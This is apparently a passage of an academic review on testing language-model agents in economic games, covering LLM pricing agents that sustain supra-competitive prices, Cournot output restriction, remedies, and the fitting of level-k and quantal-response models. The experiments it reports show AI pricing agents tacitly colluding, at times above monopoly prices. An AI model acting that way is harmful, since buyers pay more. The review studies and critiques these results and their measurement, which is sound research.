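Competing firms may well use pricing tools built on different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated this in a four-seller market, using a cheap model from each of four companies: gemini-3.1-flash-lite, claude-haiku-4-5, gpt-5-nano and deepseek-flash, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The Nash price in this market is 1.331 and the monopoly price is 2.054. Lee ran each of eleven model combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The table shows the last 50 rounds for eight of the combinations. A run counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those rounds.

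| Sellers | Index on profit | Average price | Index on price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.80 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 1.33 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 1.78 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 1.03 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.68 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.32 | 16 |
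| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.11 | 5 |

The four GPT sellers' prices drifted well above the monopoly level in 14 of the 20 runs and below cost in two, though on profit alone they look like the most competitive sellers in the table. The DeepSeek average is also misleading, because half of the runs ended near the Nash price and the other half settled between 1.6 and 2.2.

The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in unmixed markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the market with one seller of each kind was clearly less profitable than the average unmixed market. Among the other mixed markets, profits were higher when Gemini took part, but none of the individual effects was statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

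Opening prices explain much of this pattern. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude sellers rarely changed them. Prices in markets with Gemini sellers started higher and tended to end higher. But when Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared a market, the DeepSeek sellers gained more. They charged 1.79 on average and had an index of 0.87, while the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 and had an index of 0.59.

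### Competition in quantities

In Cournot games, firms choose quantities instead of prices, and they collude by producing less. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) also lets firms invest in lowering their costs. Against a program that always played the Nash equilibrium, GPT-4 found the equilibrium in all three runs, GPT-4o in two of three and GPT-4 Turbo in one of three. GPT-4 also found it against a program that played the best response to the previous round.

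Two GPT-4 agents facing each other did not settle at the Nash equilibrium. In nine runs of 300 rounds, they produced as little as half the Nash output, and average prices ranged from 110 to more than 180 percent of the Nash price. In a market with five GPT-4 firms of different sizes, prices were 12 to 32 percent above the Nash price. The four larger firms held back output, while the smallest produced more than its Nash quantity and earned more than twice its Nash profit. When best-response programs took over the two largest firms, prices fell almost to the Nash level.

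The wording of the prompt can matter in these games, as it did in the Cournot experiment in the first section, but telling agents not to collude may have little effect. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a Cournot market with two products. According to Lee, prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. In an earlier experiment with this market, each firm withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. Detecting that kind of collusion requires a measure of how firms divide the market as well as an index of profits.

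### Whether high prices show collusion

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a 2026 position paper, makes the usual inference that firms can earn more than the Nash profit only by colluding. This is true by definition if collusion is defined broadly enough. Fish and colleagues, for example, use "algorithmic collusion" for any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. But in economics, "collusion" usually implies that sellers keep prices high because they expect a price cut to provoke retaliation, and high prices can arise without that expectation.

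Sellers may simply fail to find better prices. In four of Lee's 20 runs with Gemini alone, all four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, and each earned 0.034 per potential buyer. A seller that cut its price to 1.79 on its own would have earned 0.54, and if all four had moved to the monopoly price, each would have earned 0.20. The agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, but it served neither their individual nor their joint interests. Agents that stopped at 2.10 may have done so for equally poor reasons and reached a more profitable price by chance.

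Slow learning can have the same effect. An algorithm that has rarely tried low prices has little evidence that they are profitable. Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022) raised this objection to the Q-learning results, arguing that too little exploration can produce prices that only look collusive. Another possible cause is a shared bias. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two sellers who rely on the same language model, which has a built-in tendency towards high prices.

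Prices can also stay high when neither algorithm makes threats, as Deshpande and Jacobson note when discussing earlier theory. Nisan and Zerah identify a class of learners for which this cannot happen in the two-firm logit market. These learners almost never use a price if some other price would have earned more in nearly every past round. When two of them compete, both end up charging close to the Nash price in almost every round. The class includes several standard algorithms, even versions that take the last round's prices into account. Q-learning is not in the class because it also values future profits, so it can learn to forgo an immediately profitable price cut.

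#### Testing competence

To rule out failed optimisation, researchers can first check that an agent finds good prices in an easier setting, such as a monopoly. Fish and colleagues ran five models as monopolists. Within 100 rounds, GPT-4 was earning at least 99 percent of the maximum profit almost all the time, while none of the other four found the right price. But a monopolist faces the same demand in every round, whereas a seller with a rival has to learn while the rival's price keeps changing, so an agent that succeeds as a monopolist may still fail in competition.

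Deshpande and Jacobson argue that their GPT-4 agents restricted output deliberately. The agents nearly always chose the best investment, and a computer simulation showed that best-response play would have returned to equilibrium from any point within a few rounds. Neither finding is conclusive. The best investment was almost always the maximum allowed, which is much easier to find than the right output. The simulation shows what best-response programs would have done, not whether GPT-4 could have done the same. GPT-4's success against such a program is better evidence that it could, although that opponent kept moving the market back towards equilibrium.

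If prices start near the Nash level, later high prices are harder to attribute to agents that opened high and stopped adjusting too soon. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* set first-round prices within 0.05 of Nash for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Over 20 runs of 300 rounds, prices still averaged 1.669 and the profit index averaged 0.44.

#### Testing for retaliation

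Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation by estimating how an agent's price depended on its rival's previous price. A price cut of 1 by the rival was associated with a cut by the agent in the next round of 0.10 under the profitability prompt and 0.02 under the undercutting prompt. The researchers consider this consistent with rewards and punishments.

But a seller that isn't trying to punish its rival would also follow a price cut, because its own most profitable price, its best response, falls too. In this market, it falls by about 0.4 for each cut of 1. Following a rival's cut therefore does not distinguish punishment from ordinary competition. A seller punishes its rival only if it prices below its best response and gives up profit.

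The estimated responses are also too weak to deter price cuts. Starting from the monopoly price, a small temporary cut raises profit unless the rival's later cuts add up to at least the same amount. With the profitability prompt, the rival's cuts add up to about a fifth of the initial cut, even after allowing for the persistence of the agent's own prices. However, these averages could miss rare but severe price wars, and agents might fear a price war even if none occurs.

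Fish and colleagues tested the role of fear more directly. They rewound their runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while notes about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Both effects are small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.925.

Another of their results fits calculated deterrence less well. Sellers that keep prices high only to avoid future punishment should cut them more readily if they care less about the future. Yet when the researchers modified the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. They suggest that mentioning the future may have made the agents think about it more, since the agents' notes discussed price wars more often.

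A forced price cut would be a better test. The experimenter waits until prices have settled, lowers one seller's price for one round, then returns control to the agent. If threats are holding prices up, the rival should price below its best response for a few rounds before both sellers return to the high price. The first seller should lose more from this response than it gained from the cut. If the rival does nothing, the cut was profitable and the agent had failed to try it. The experimenter also needs a copy of each run without the forced cut for comparison, because prices might have moved anyway.

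Lee's data include price cuts that the agents chose themselves. After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, the seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time. For Claude sellers the figure was 18 percent. The rivals' cuts may have happened in unusual circumstances, so they are weaker evidence than forced cuts. Still, sellers that respond to only about one in five undercuts do little to enforce a high price.

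Reading an agent's written reasoning is a poor substitute for these tests. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that altering a model's internal activations moved its profit index from 0.01 to 0.78. A second model, which read the first model's reasoning, put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent throughout.

### Attempts to lower prices

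The right remedy for high prices depends on their cause. Better optimisation should help if the agents are bad at finding profitable price cuts, but it could make matters worse if they avoid cutting prices because they expect retaliation.

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. When *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested this with the small DeepSeek model, the profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.19, but the average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90. Adding a definition of a cartel lowered the index to 0.01 but raised the average price to 2.07, above the monopoly level. Judged by the profit index alone, the instructions would have looked almost completely successful. Similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4, so the failure may be specific to weaker models.

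*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compares three remedies using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the two prompts from Fish and colleagues. The first is a warning that somebody is monitoring the market. The second deducts expected damages from a firm's profits, and the damages grow the longer the firm charges more than the Nash price. The third adds a seller that sets random prices centred on 1.47, which lowers the Nash price for the other two to about 1.38. Garra bases the collusion index on price.

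| Remedy | Price (profitability prompt) | Index | Price (undercutting prompt) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 1.398 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.24 | 1.453 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.08 | 1.432 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | −0.37 | 1.290 | −0.57 |

The damages worked even though the agents saw only their reduced profits, not the rule that reduced them. The extra seller lowered prices most, though partly through ordinary competition, and pushed them below the level that would maximise each firm's own profit. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each figure comes from only seven runs. The undercutting prompt kept prices below the Nash level even without a remedy, whereas the same prompt had led GPT-4 to charge well above it.

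### The index in regulation

Regulators cannot calculate the index for a real market because they do not know the demand formula and often do not know firms' costs, so field studies rely on other comparisons. Lee cites research on German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), who found that margins in markets with two stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

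A high index would not prove an offence either, since antitrust law generally requires an agreement between firms. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that the law tolerates collusion without an agreement only because people find it hard to sustain, and that AI agents do not have this difficulty. It proposes that companies should have to certify an agent's behaviour in simulated markets before letting it set real prices. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so developers could not train models to pass them.

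Critics can object that simulations leave out features of real markets, such as changing demand and new competitors, and that the rule would hold software to a stricter standard than human managers. The position paper replies that real markets also have features that make coordination easier, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons. This is a reason to test agents in more varied markets, but it does not show that results from a two-firm simulation will hold in real ones.

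If regulators adopted certification, whether an agent passed would depend on the index they chose. The DeepSeek agents that charged 2.07 would pass a test based on profit, although their customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged. A regulator concerned with customers could measure consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay. Lee measured it and found that buyers facing four Gemini sellers were worse off on average than under a joint monopoly, even though the profit index in that market was only 0.72.

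## The assumption that players are rational

A seller that fails to find a profitable price cut may charge the same price as one that finds it but decides against it. Equilibrium analysis rules out both cases by assuming that players are rational, an assumption with three parts. First, each player's preferences match the payoffs in the table, which economists try to ensure by paying their subjects. Second, each player computes a best response to whatever it expects the others to do. Third, each player believes that the others are rational and that they believe the same of everyone else.

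Some games need only the first two parts. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so an agent that wants points and can compare payoffs will reach the equilibrium without any beliefs about its opponent. The guessing game, in which the player whose guess is closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins, usually needs all three.

### Why zero loses the guessing game

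Guesses cannot exceed 100, so two-thirds of the average cannot exceed 66.7, and guessing higher than 66.7 never does better than guessing 66.7. A player who expects the others to reason the same way can rule out everything above 44.4, then everything above 29.6, and so on. Each step multiplies the limit by two-thirds and adds another layer of belief about what the others believe. The limit falls below 1 after twelve steps.

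Suppose an agent plays against nine people who stop much earlier. Five of them expect random guesses, which average 50, so they choose 33. The other four think one step further and choose 22. If the agent picks the equilibrium number, 0, two-thirds of the average is 16.9 and the people who chose 22 win. If it picks 18, two-thirds of the average is 18.1 and the agent wins. The winning number in Rubinstein's class was also 18. As in the traveler's dilemma with a small penalty, a key that contains only the equilibrium would reward the worse choice.

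People seem to adjust their guesses to their opponents. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) describes an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes in which people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. The rules and the equilibrium were the same in both cases, so the difference presumably came from what people expected of their opponents.

With two players, an agent's beliefs about its opponent no longer matter. If the guesses are a and b, the target is (a + b)/3. This is below the midpoint, (a + b)/2, so the lower guess always wins and 0 cannot lose. An agent that picks 20 in a group of ten may have judged the group well, but one that does so against a single opponent has miscalculated or does not want to win.

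### Two defences of equilibrium

One defence of equilibrium is that rational players who know each other to be rational can reason their way to it. This works in the guessing game, where repeated elimination leaves only 0, but not in general. The stag hunt has more than one equilibrium, so two hunters who know each other to be rational can still expect different ones and end up in neither.

For two players, the argument works if each also knows what the other expects. If Row knows Column's expectation and knows that Column is rational, Row will expect Column to play only best responses to that expectation. The same is true with the roles reversed. Each expectation then contains only best responses to the other, so together they form a Nash equilibrium. But strangers who meet once are unlikely to know each other's expectations.

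The other defence is that players learn. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that, under certain conditions, players in an infinitely repeated game eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of that repeated game. Each player must update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and always play a best response to them. Its initial beliefs must also contain a "grain of truth", which means that they give a positive probability to every event that the players' actual strategies could produce.

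The grain can be very small. Suppose a player thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its opponent always cooperates and a 99 percent chance that the opponent flips a coin each round. After the opponent cooperates ten times in a row, Bayes' rule raises the 1 percent to 91 percent. If the player had started at zero, the probability would have stayed at zero no matter how many times the opponent cooperated.

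John Nachbar later showed that these requirements often conflict. A player who best responds to a wide range of possible opponents may end up with a strategy that those opponents never considered possible. Thomas Norman answered in 2022 that players need to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes, although the conflict remains in some games.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends this work to language models, which do not reliably choose the best action given their beliefs. Kang's agent randomly draws one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy, with each hypothesis weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is, and plays a best response to it. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the agent's expected loss is at most the probability that two such draws differ. If the agent gives one hypothesis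 90 percent and another 10 percent, the loss is at most 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. At 99 percent and 1 percent, it is at most 0.02. The loss disappears as evidence accumulates, and Kang proves that play eventually comes close to an equilibrium of the repeated game.

The proof has several conditions:

- The game repeats without end, and everyone sees every action.
- Each agent considers a finite list of opponent strategies that includes the true one.
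- The evidence eventually singles out the true strategy, or leaves only strategies that present the agent with the same decision problem.
- At least one player can announce a fixed action, let the others respond to it, and still do as well as the lowest payoff the others could force on it in a single round.

Matching pennies fails the last condition, because a player who announces heads loses a penny, while one who plays heads and tails with equal probability breaks even on average. The learning theorem therefore excludes some of the games in which equilibrium makes the best answer key. The learning defence is least needed in those games, because the minimax theorem already supports equilibrium play in them. The learning theorem sets no limit on how long learning takes in the games it covers, and it does not determine which equilibrium the players reach.

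Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games, running each game 20 times for at least 200 rounds. The table shows how often play matched an equilibrium in rounds 190 to 200. The middle column counts any one-round equilibrium or cooperative path, so both mutual defection and mutual cooperation count as successes in the prisoner's dilemma. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Kang described a particular cooperative strategy in the prompt and told the agent to expect it.

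| How the agent chooses | Any equilibrium | The described cooperative path |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly, with reasoning turned off | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% in all five |
| Predicts the opponent's next move, then acts | 100% in all five | 0% in all five |
| Draws an opponent strategy and responds to it | 100% in all five | 99.5–100% |

When the agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations, the third method followed the cooperative path 73 to 79 percent of the time, and the other two never exceeded 15 percent.

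In the third method, Kang supplied the list of possible strategies, and the agent's software simulated candidate plans and picked the best one. The experiment shows that a language model can behave as the theorem predicts with this help, but not that it would meet the conditions without it.

Other evidence suggests that models may not keep updating their beliefs properly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compared changes in three open-weight models' beliefs about an opponent with the changes that Bayes' rule required. In repeated matrix games, when beliefs were decoded from the models' internal activations, the correlation between the actual and required changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and the updates became too small. Larger or newer models may do better, but even then learning would not justify assuming equilibrium play in a single game against a stranger.

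### Players who reason only a few steps

Economists who want to predict what people do have mostly weakened the assumption of rationality. Level-k models weaken its third part. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. In the guessing game with a large group, players at levels 0 to 3 guess 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 on average.

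A level-3 player in this model thinks that everyone else is at level 2, which is an odd thing for a sophisticated player to believe. Cognitive hierarchy models instead assume that a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level k usually follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = τᵏe^(−τ)/k!

Here τ is the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player, so a level-2 player expects 40 percent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. That player predicts an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7.

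| Steps of reasoning | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | about 22 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, even a player who reasons without limit guesses well above 0, because its guess is the best response to the actual population, which includes people who reason less.

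Both models depend on what level 0 does. Random choice is a reasonable starting point for people who don't know what to do, but it may be a poor one for language models. In Foster's experiment, several of them nearly always chose the first-listed action. If level 0 picks the first-listed action, the predictions for every higher level can change too.

### Players who make mistakes

Quantal response equilibrium weakens the second part of the assumption. As *Social Learning in the Ultimatum Game* explains this concept, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced, players choose with some randomness and believe that the others do so as well. In the usual logit version, the probability of choosing action a is

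P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b))

U(a) is the action's average payoff given how the other players actually choose, and the sum covers all the actions b available to the player. The parameter λ measures how sharply the player responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always choosing a best response.

Goeree and Holt's version of matching pennies shows how this works. Row earns 8 for Top and Left, 2 for Bottom and Right, and 1 otherwise. Column earns 2 where Row earns 1, and 1 elsewhere. If Row plays Top with probability p and Column plays Left with probability q, Top earns Row 8q − 1 more than Bottom, and Left earns Column 1 − 2p more than Right. The logit formula then gives two equations:

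p = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(8q − 1))]

q = 1 / [1 + exp(λ(2p − 1))]

Each player's errors affect the other's payoffs, so a computer has to solve both equations together.

| λ | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 33% |
| 2 | 82% | 22% |
| 10 | 60% | 13% |
| Unlimited (Nash) | 50% | 12.5% |
| People in the experiment | 96% | 16% |

Nash equilibrium cannot explain why people favoured Top, but quantal response can. Column sometimes plays Left by mistake, and when the chance of Left exceeds one in eight, Top is the better choice for Row.

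The fit is still poor, since no value of λ raises Top above about 85 percent. A researcher could fix this by giving each player a separate λ, and values of about 11.4 for Row and 1.8 for Column reproduce 96 and 16 percent exactly. But two free parameters can easily match two observations, so the match would not be evidence for the theory. The economists Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved in 2008 that quantal response can reproduce any pattern of choices in a single game if researchers can choose any error distribution.

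Other theories can explain the same choices by changing a different part of the assumption. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* found play much closer to equilibrium than in earlier experiments. The quantal response model that fitted best included a degree of spite, so it also changed the assumption about what players want. The paper cites other explanations of the original result, based on concern for others and on aversion to uncertainty about the opponent's strategy. In other games, the theories' predictions hardly differ. *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions* notes that quantal response and Nash predictions are often so close that earlier experiments on physical coordination could not distinguish them.

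Researchers can guard against overfitting by estimating λ or τ in one set of games and using it to predict choices in another. An estimate of λ carries over only if the payoffs are in the same units, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

### What the fitted parameters measure

Some researchers now use these models to measure how deeply language models reason. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent's earnings are a poor guide to this, since a naive player with favourable payoffs can earn more than an opponent who predicts it perfectly. The study instead fitted level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to the choices of six language models in 15 two-player games. When the language models had no record of earlier rounds, their average levels ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 in the level-k model and from 0.44 to 1.25 in the cognitive hierarchy model. Llama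 3.1 70B ranked first of the six in the level-k model and third in the cognitive hierarchy model.

The level-k version has six free parameters per player. Each of the four possible levels has its own share, with the shares summing to one, and each level above 0 has its own error rate. In a two-action game, the player's 30 choices yield only one frequency. Liu and colleagues' formula for the fit covers one game at a time. If they also estimated the parameters one game at a time, many combinations would have fitted equally well. They rejected a fifth level, which they described as overfitting, because it barely improved the fit.

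They also report that each language model's level varied little between opponents, which they take as evidence that the benchmark is robust. But the basic prompt contained no information about the opponent, so the agent had nothing to adjust to. The levels also varied little when the agent had a record of earlier rounds, which is a more informative result.

Adding that record raised the average level of all six models. They may not have reasoned more deeply about their opponents, because an agent can find a good response just by counting the opponent's past moves. Letting the agent discuss the game with an adviser, another copy of the same model, lowered the level of five of the six. Liu and colleagues suggest that the conversations may have made the agents more cooperative.

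If so, the fitted level does not separate an agent's aims from its ability. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player at level 1 or above defects, while a level-0 player cooperates half the time. So an agent that cooperates in 40 percent of rounds looks like a level-0 player 80 percent of the time, which gives a τ of about 0.22. An agent that understood the game perfectly and chose to cooperate every time would get a τ of zero.

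The largest study of this kind has the same difficulty. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues) tested 22 language models in 13 games, with 30 trials of each, and combined the two approaches. In the combined model, the number of reasoning steps follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ, and a player at level k uses the logit formula with λ = γk, so players who reason through more steps also make fewer mistakes. The researchers chose the τ and γ that made the observed choices most likely, and used τ as their measure of strategic reasoning.

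OpenAI's o1 had the highest τ of all 22 models in the basic competitive game, at 4.74, and the lowest in the basic prisoner's dilemma, at 0.14. Putting its fitted values for the prisoner's dilemma back into the formula gives a cooperation rate of about 43 percent. A small IBM model, Granite 3.1 MoE, had the highest τ in that game, although an agent that always chose the second row out of habit would do just as well. Jia and colleagues attribute o1's uneven results to its tendency to choose the option with the best worst case, which they consider too cautious for games with mixed motives. But in a prisoner's dilemma that option is defection, so caution should have given o1 a high τ.

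Many of the τ estimates don't measure depth, because when γ is zero, players at every level choose at random and any τ fits the data equally well. Among the 16 main models, γ rounds to 0.000 in 79 of the 208 combinations of model and game. For example, Claude 3 Opus has the fourth-highest τ in the basic cooperation game, 3.39, but its γ is 0.000. Jia and colleagues also report that asking Claude 3 Opus to reason step by step raised its τ in the basic competitive game from 1.13 to 4.26, the largest gain in their comparison. The γ for the starting estimate is again 0.000, so the size of the gain is unknown.

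### Playing by the textbook and playing like people

Level-k and quantal response models describe people, so fitting them to language models makes most sense if language models fail in similar ways to people. Teo's review of 15 comparisons suggests that they often don't. Language models tended to be fairer than people in bargaining games, more cooperative in social dilemmas and closer to equilibrium in guessing games, but they did worse in a game that required coordination. How large these differences are is less clear, because Teo could rarely extract comparable figures from the published abstracts.

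Teo gives two reasons why a language model might be a poor substitute for a human subject. The model may fail to find the theoretical solution, which a better model could correct. Or it may find the solution when people do not, in which case a better model would match people even less closely. Teo proposes that in well-known games, language models reproduce the textbook answer from their training data, while people deviate from it because their ability to compute is limited.

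Some of the review's own evidence contradicts this proposal. The textbook answer to a one-round prisoner's dilemma is to defect, but GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of games, compared with 37 percent for people. The proposal better fits the guessing game and a study of ultimatum bargaining in which models with stronger reasoning came closer to theory than to human behaviour.

Training may explain part of the pattern. Developers first train a base model to continue text, much of it written by people, and then align it by training it further to give answers that people approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models as predictors of 10,050 human decisions in repeated games. The study measured how well the probabilities that each model gave to the possible choices correlated with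 what people did.

Base models predicted people better than aligned models did in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. They still won by about five to one when both models received the same plain-text prompt, so prompt format doesn't explain the result. But aligned models won by about four to one in one-round games and two to one in choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the repeated games, before the players had any history to react to.

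Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment shifts predictions away from how people do act and towards how they should. That helps in simple games, where equilibrium correlates with human choices at 0.62, but not once people retaliate or return favours. The comparison excludes pairs of models in which either gave too little probability to the valid answers or both predicted poorly, so the win counts cover only about half of the possible comparisons in repeated games.

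Predicting people is a different task from playing against them, but the result bears on the third part of rationality. If an aligned agent relies on similar predictions when it plays, it may expect people to play more like textbook players than they do. It could then compute the best response to the play it expects and still lose, like the player who chooses 0 against a group whose reasoning stops at 22.

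### Inability or a different aim

When an agent departs from equilibrium, an evaluator can learn more by checking separately what the agent has observed, what it believes and what it does. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* did this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in games against an opponent that chose its actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to read the opponent's strategy from the language model's internal activations just before the language model chose an action. They treated this reading as the agent's belief and calculated how much the agent would have earned by playing a best response to it.

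Llama's own choices closed about a third of the gap between random and optimal play. Best responses to its decoded beliefs about the opponent would have closed 96 percent of the remaining gap and earned more than its own choices in about 95 percent of games. The models also earned less than they would have by acting on the beliefs they stated when asked. Poor information about the opponent was therefore not the main problem.

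At least part of the gap is an error, because the models favoured whichever option was labelled A. When the best response had that label, they often gave it a probability above 0.9, and when it was labelled B, they gave it much less. They still favoured A after the researchers swapped the labels. Concern for the other player would not produce this pattern, because the models' choices would then depend on the payoffs rather than the labels. It could in principle explain the rest of the gap, since an agent that cares about its opponent's points will not always maximise its own.

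The letter bias explains only some of the poor play, and writing the decoded belief into the prompt did not consistently raise the models' earnings. The gap was smaller in the most advanced models tested. For GPT-5.4 mini, it nearly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

An evaluator can test whether an agent has an aim other than maximizing its own payoff without access to the model's activations. Suppose the agent knows that its opponent will cooperate and must choose between A and B. A gives each player 3, while B gives the agent 5 and the opponent 0. An agent that chooses A may care about the opponent or may have made a mistake. The evaluator then raises the opponent's payoff from B to 5. B is now better for both players, so an agent that chose A out of concern for the opponent should switch. An agent that still chooses A has probably misread the game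 or chosen A because of its label. Because the agent knows the opponent's move, a wrong belief about that move cannot explain either choice.

The evaluator can also ask the agent, separately from having it play, which action earns it the most points. The question has to be about the payoff itself. Fish and colleagues asked their pricing agents whether a lower price would sell more, but this tested only whether the agents understood demand, since a price cut can raise sales and still reduce profit. It would have been better to ask which price earned the most in that round.

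Changing the description of a game while keeping its payoffs provides similar evidence. If a model defects when it sees only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma but cooperates when it reads the same game as a story, as in GT-HarmBench, the model can evidently find the equilibrium. The story may have changed what the model was trying to achieve, or the model may have inferred consequences that the payoff table left out.

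## The assumption about what players know and observe

A rational agent can act only on what it knows, so a game's solution is correct only for a particular information structure. That structure specifies who knows the payoffs, who sees which past actions, and what the players know about one another's knowledge. Changing it can change the right strategy while the payoffs stay the same. In matching pennies, Even wins if the two coins match and Odd wins if they differ. When both players choose at the same time, Even can average zero by showing heads or tails at random with equal probability. If Odd sees Even's coin before choosing, Odd can win every round whatever Even does. An evaluator still using the solution to the original game would wrongly blame Even for those losses.

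An information set is a group of points in a game that a player cannot tell apart. In ordinary matching pennies, Odd has one information set. If Odd sees the other player's coin before choosing, it has two, so it can plan a different reply to each side. Private information is something one player knows and the others do not, such as a card in poker. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

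The two-bidder first-price auction shows how much these distinctions matter. Suppose one bidder values the item at 0.90 and the other at 0.60, and bids rise in steps of 0.01.

| What the bidders know | Best bid at a value of 0.90 |
|---|---|
| Each knows only its own value | 0.45 |
| The 0.90 bidder has secretly learned the other's value | 0.31 |
| Both values are common knowledge | about 0.60 |

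In the second case, the other bidder still follows the equilibrium and bids 0.30, so 0.31 is enough to win. In the third case, the other bidder would outbid anything much below 0.60. A prompt that reveals the other bidder's value can therefore lower or raise the correct bid, depending on whether that bidder knows it was revealed.

In a repeated game, players have perfect monitoring if they all see every past action. With imperfect monitoring, they see only a signal that depends partly on the actions and partly on chance. The signal is public if everyone sees the same one and private if each player gets its own.

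### Payoffs that the agent has to discover

Suppose a seller can charge one of two prices. One earns 10 a day and the other earns 6, but the seller doesn't know which is which. On the first day, no seller can expect to earn more than 8. Over ten days, a seller that switches after a bad first day averages 9.8 a day. If an evaluator scored only the first day against the full-information optimum of 10, even the best possible seller would fall 20 percent short on average.

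*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) includes three tasks of this kind, each lasting 100 periods. In procurement, the agent buys bundles of products within a budget without knowing how useful each product is. In scheduling, it assigns workers to tasks without knowing the preferences on either side. After each attempt, it learns of one or more "blocking pairs", a worker and a task that rank each other above their current matches. In pricing, the agent sets prices while demand shifts in a regular pattern that it has to work out.

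The researchers generated the hidden parameters themselves, so they could compute the optimum. They also limited how much early mistakes count by scoring procurement on the best plan in the run, scheduling on the final assignment, and pricing on profit from the last 50 periods. The table shows results at the hardest level for models from 2024 and early 2025, with 100 as the optimum.

| | Procurement | Scheduling | Pricing |
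|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.6 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.5 | 16.1 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 3.2 | 46.7 |
| o4-mini | 60.9 | 19.8 | 49.4 |

The optimum is an upper bound, and an agent may be unable to learn enough in 100 periods to reach it. For scheduling, the researchers also ran a simple program that picks one of the reported blocking pairs at random and matches them. It scored 100 at the easiest level, 98.1 at the middle level and 76.0 at the hardest. The best score a learner can achieve at the hardest level is therefore between 76 and 100. Claude scored 64 points below the optimum at that level, and missing information cannot explain about 40 of those points.

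The same comparison favours the agents in another task. *EconEvals* includes litmus tests, which measure how an agent trades off two goals when neither choice is wrong. One asks the agent to assign workers to jobs while balancing company revenue against equal pay. To check that an agent can pursue either goal alone, *EconEvals* scored it against the full-information optimum, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.95. Two simple programs, one for each goal, averaged about 0.96, so a sensible learner would fall short of the optimum by almost as much as Claude did.

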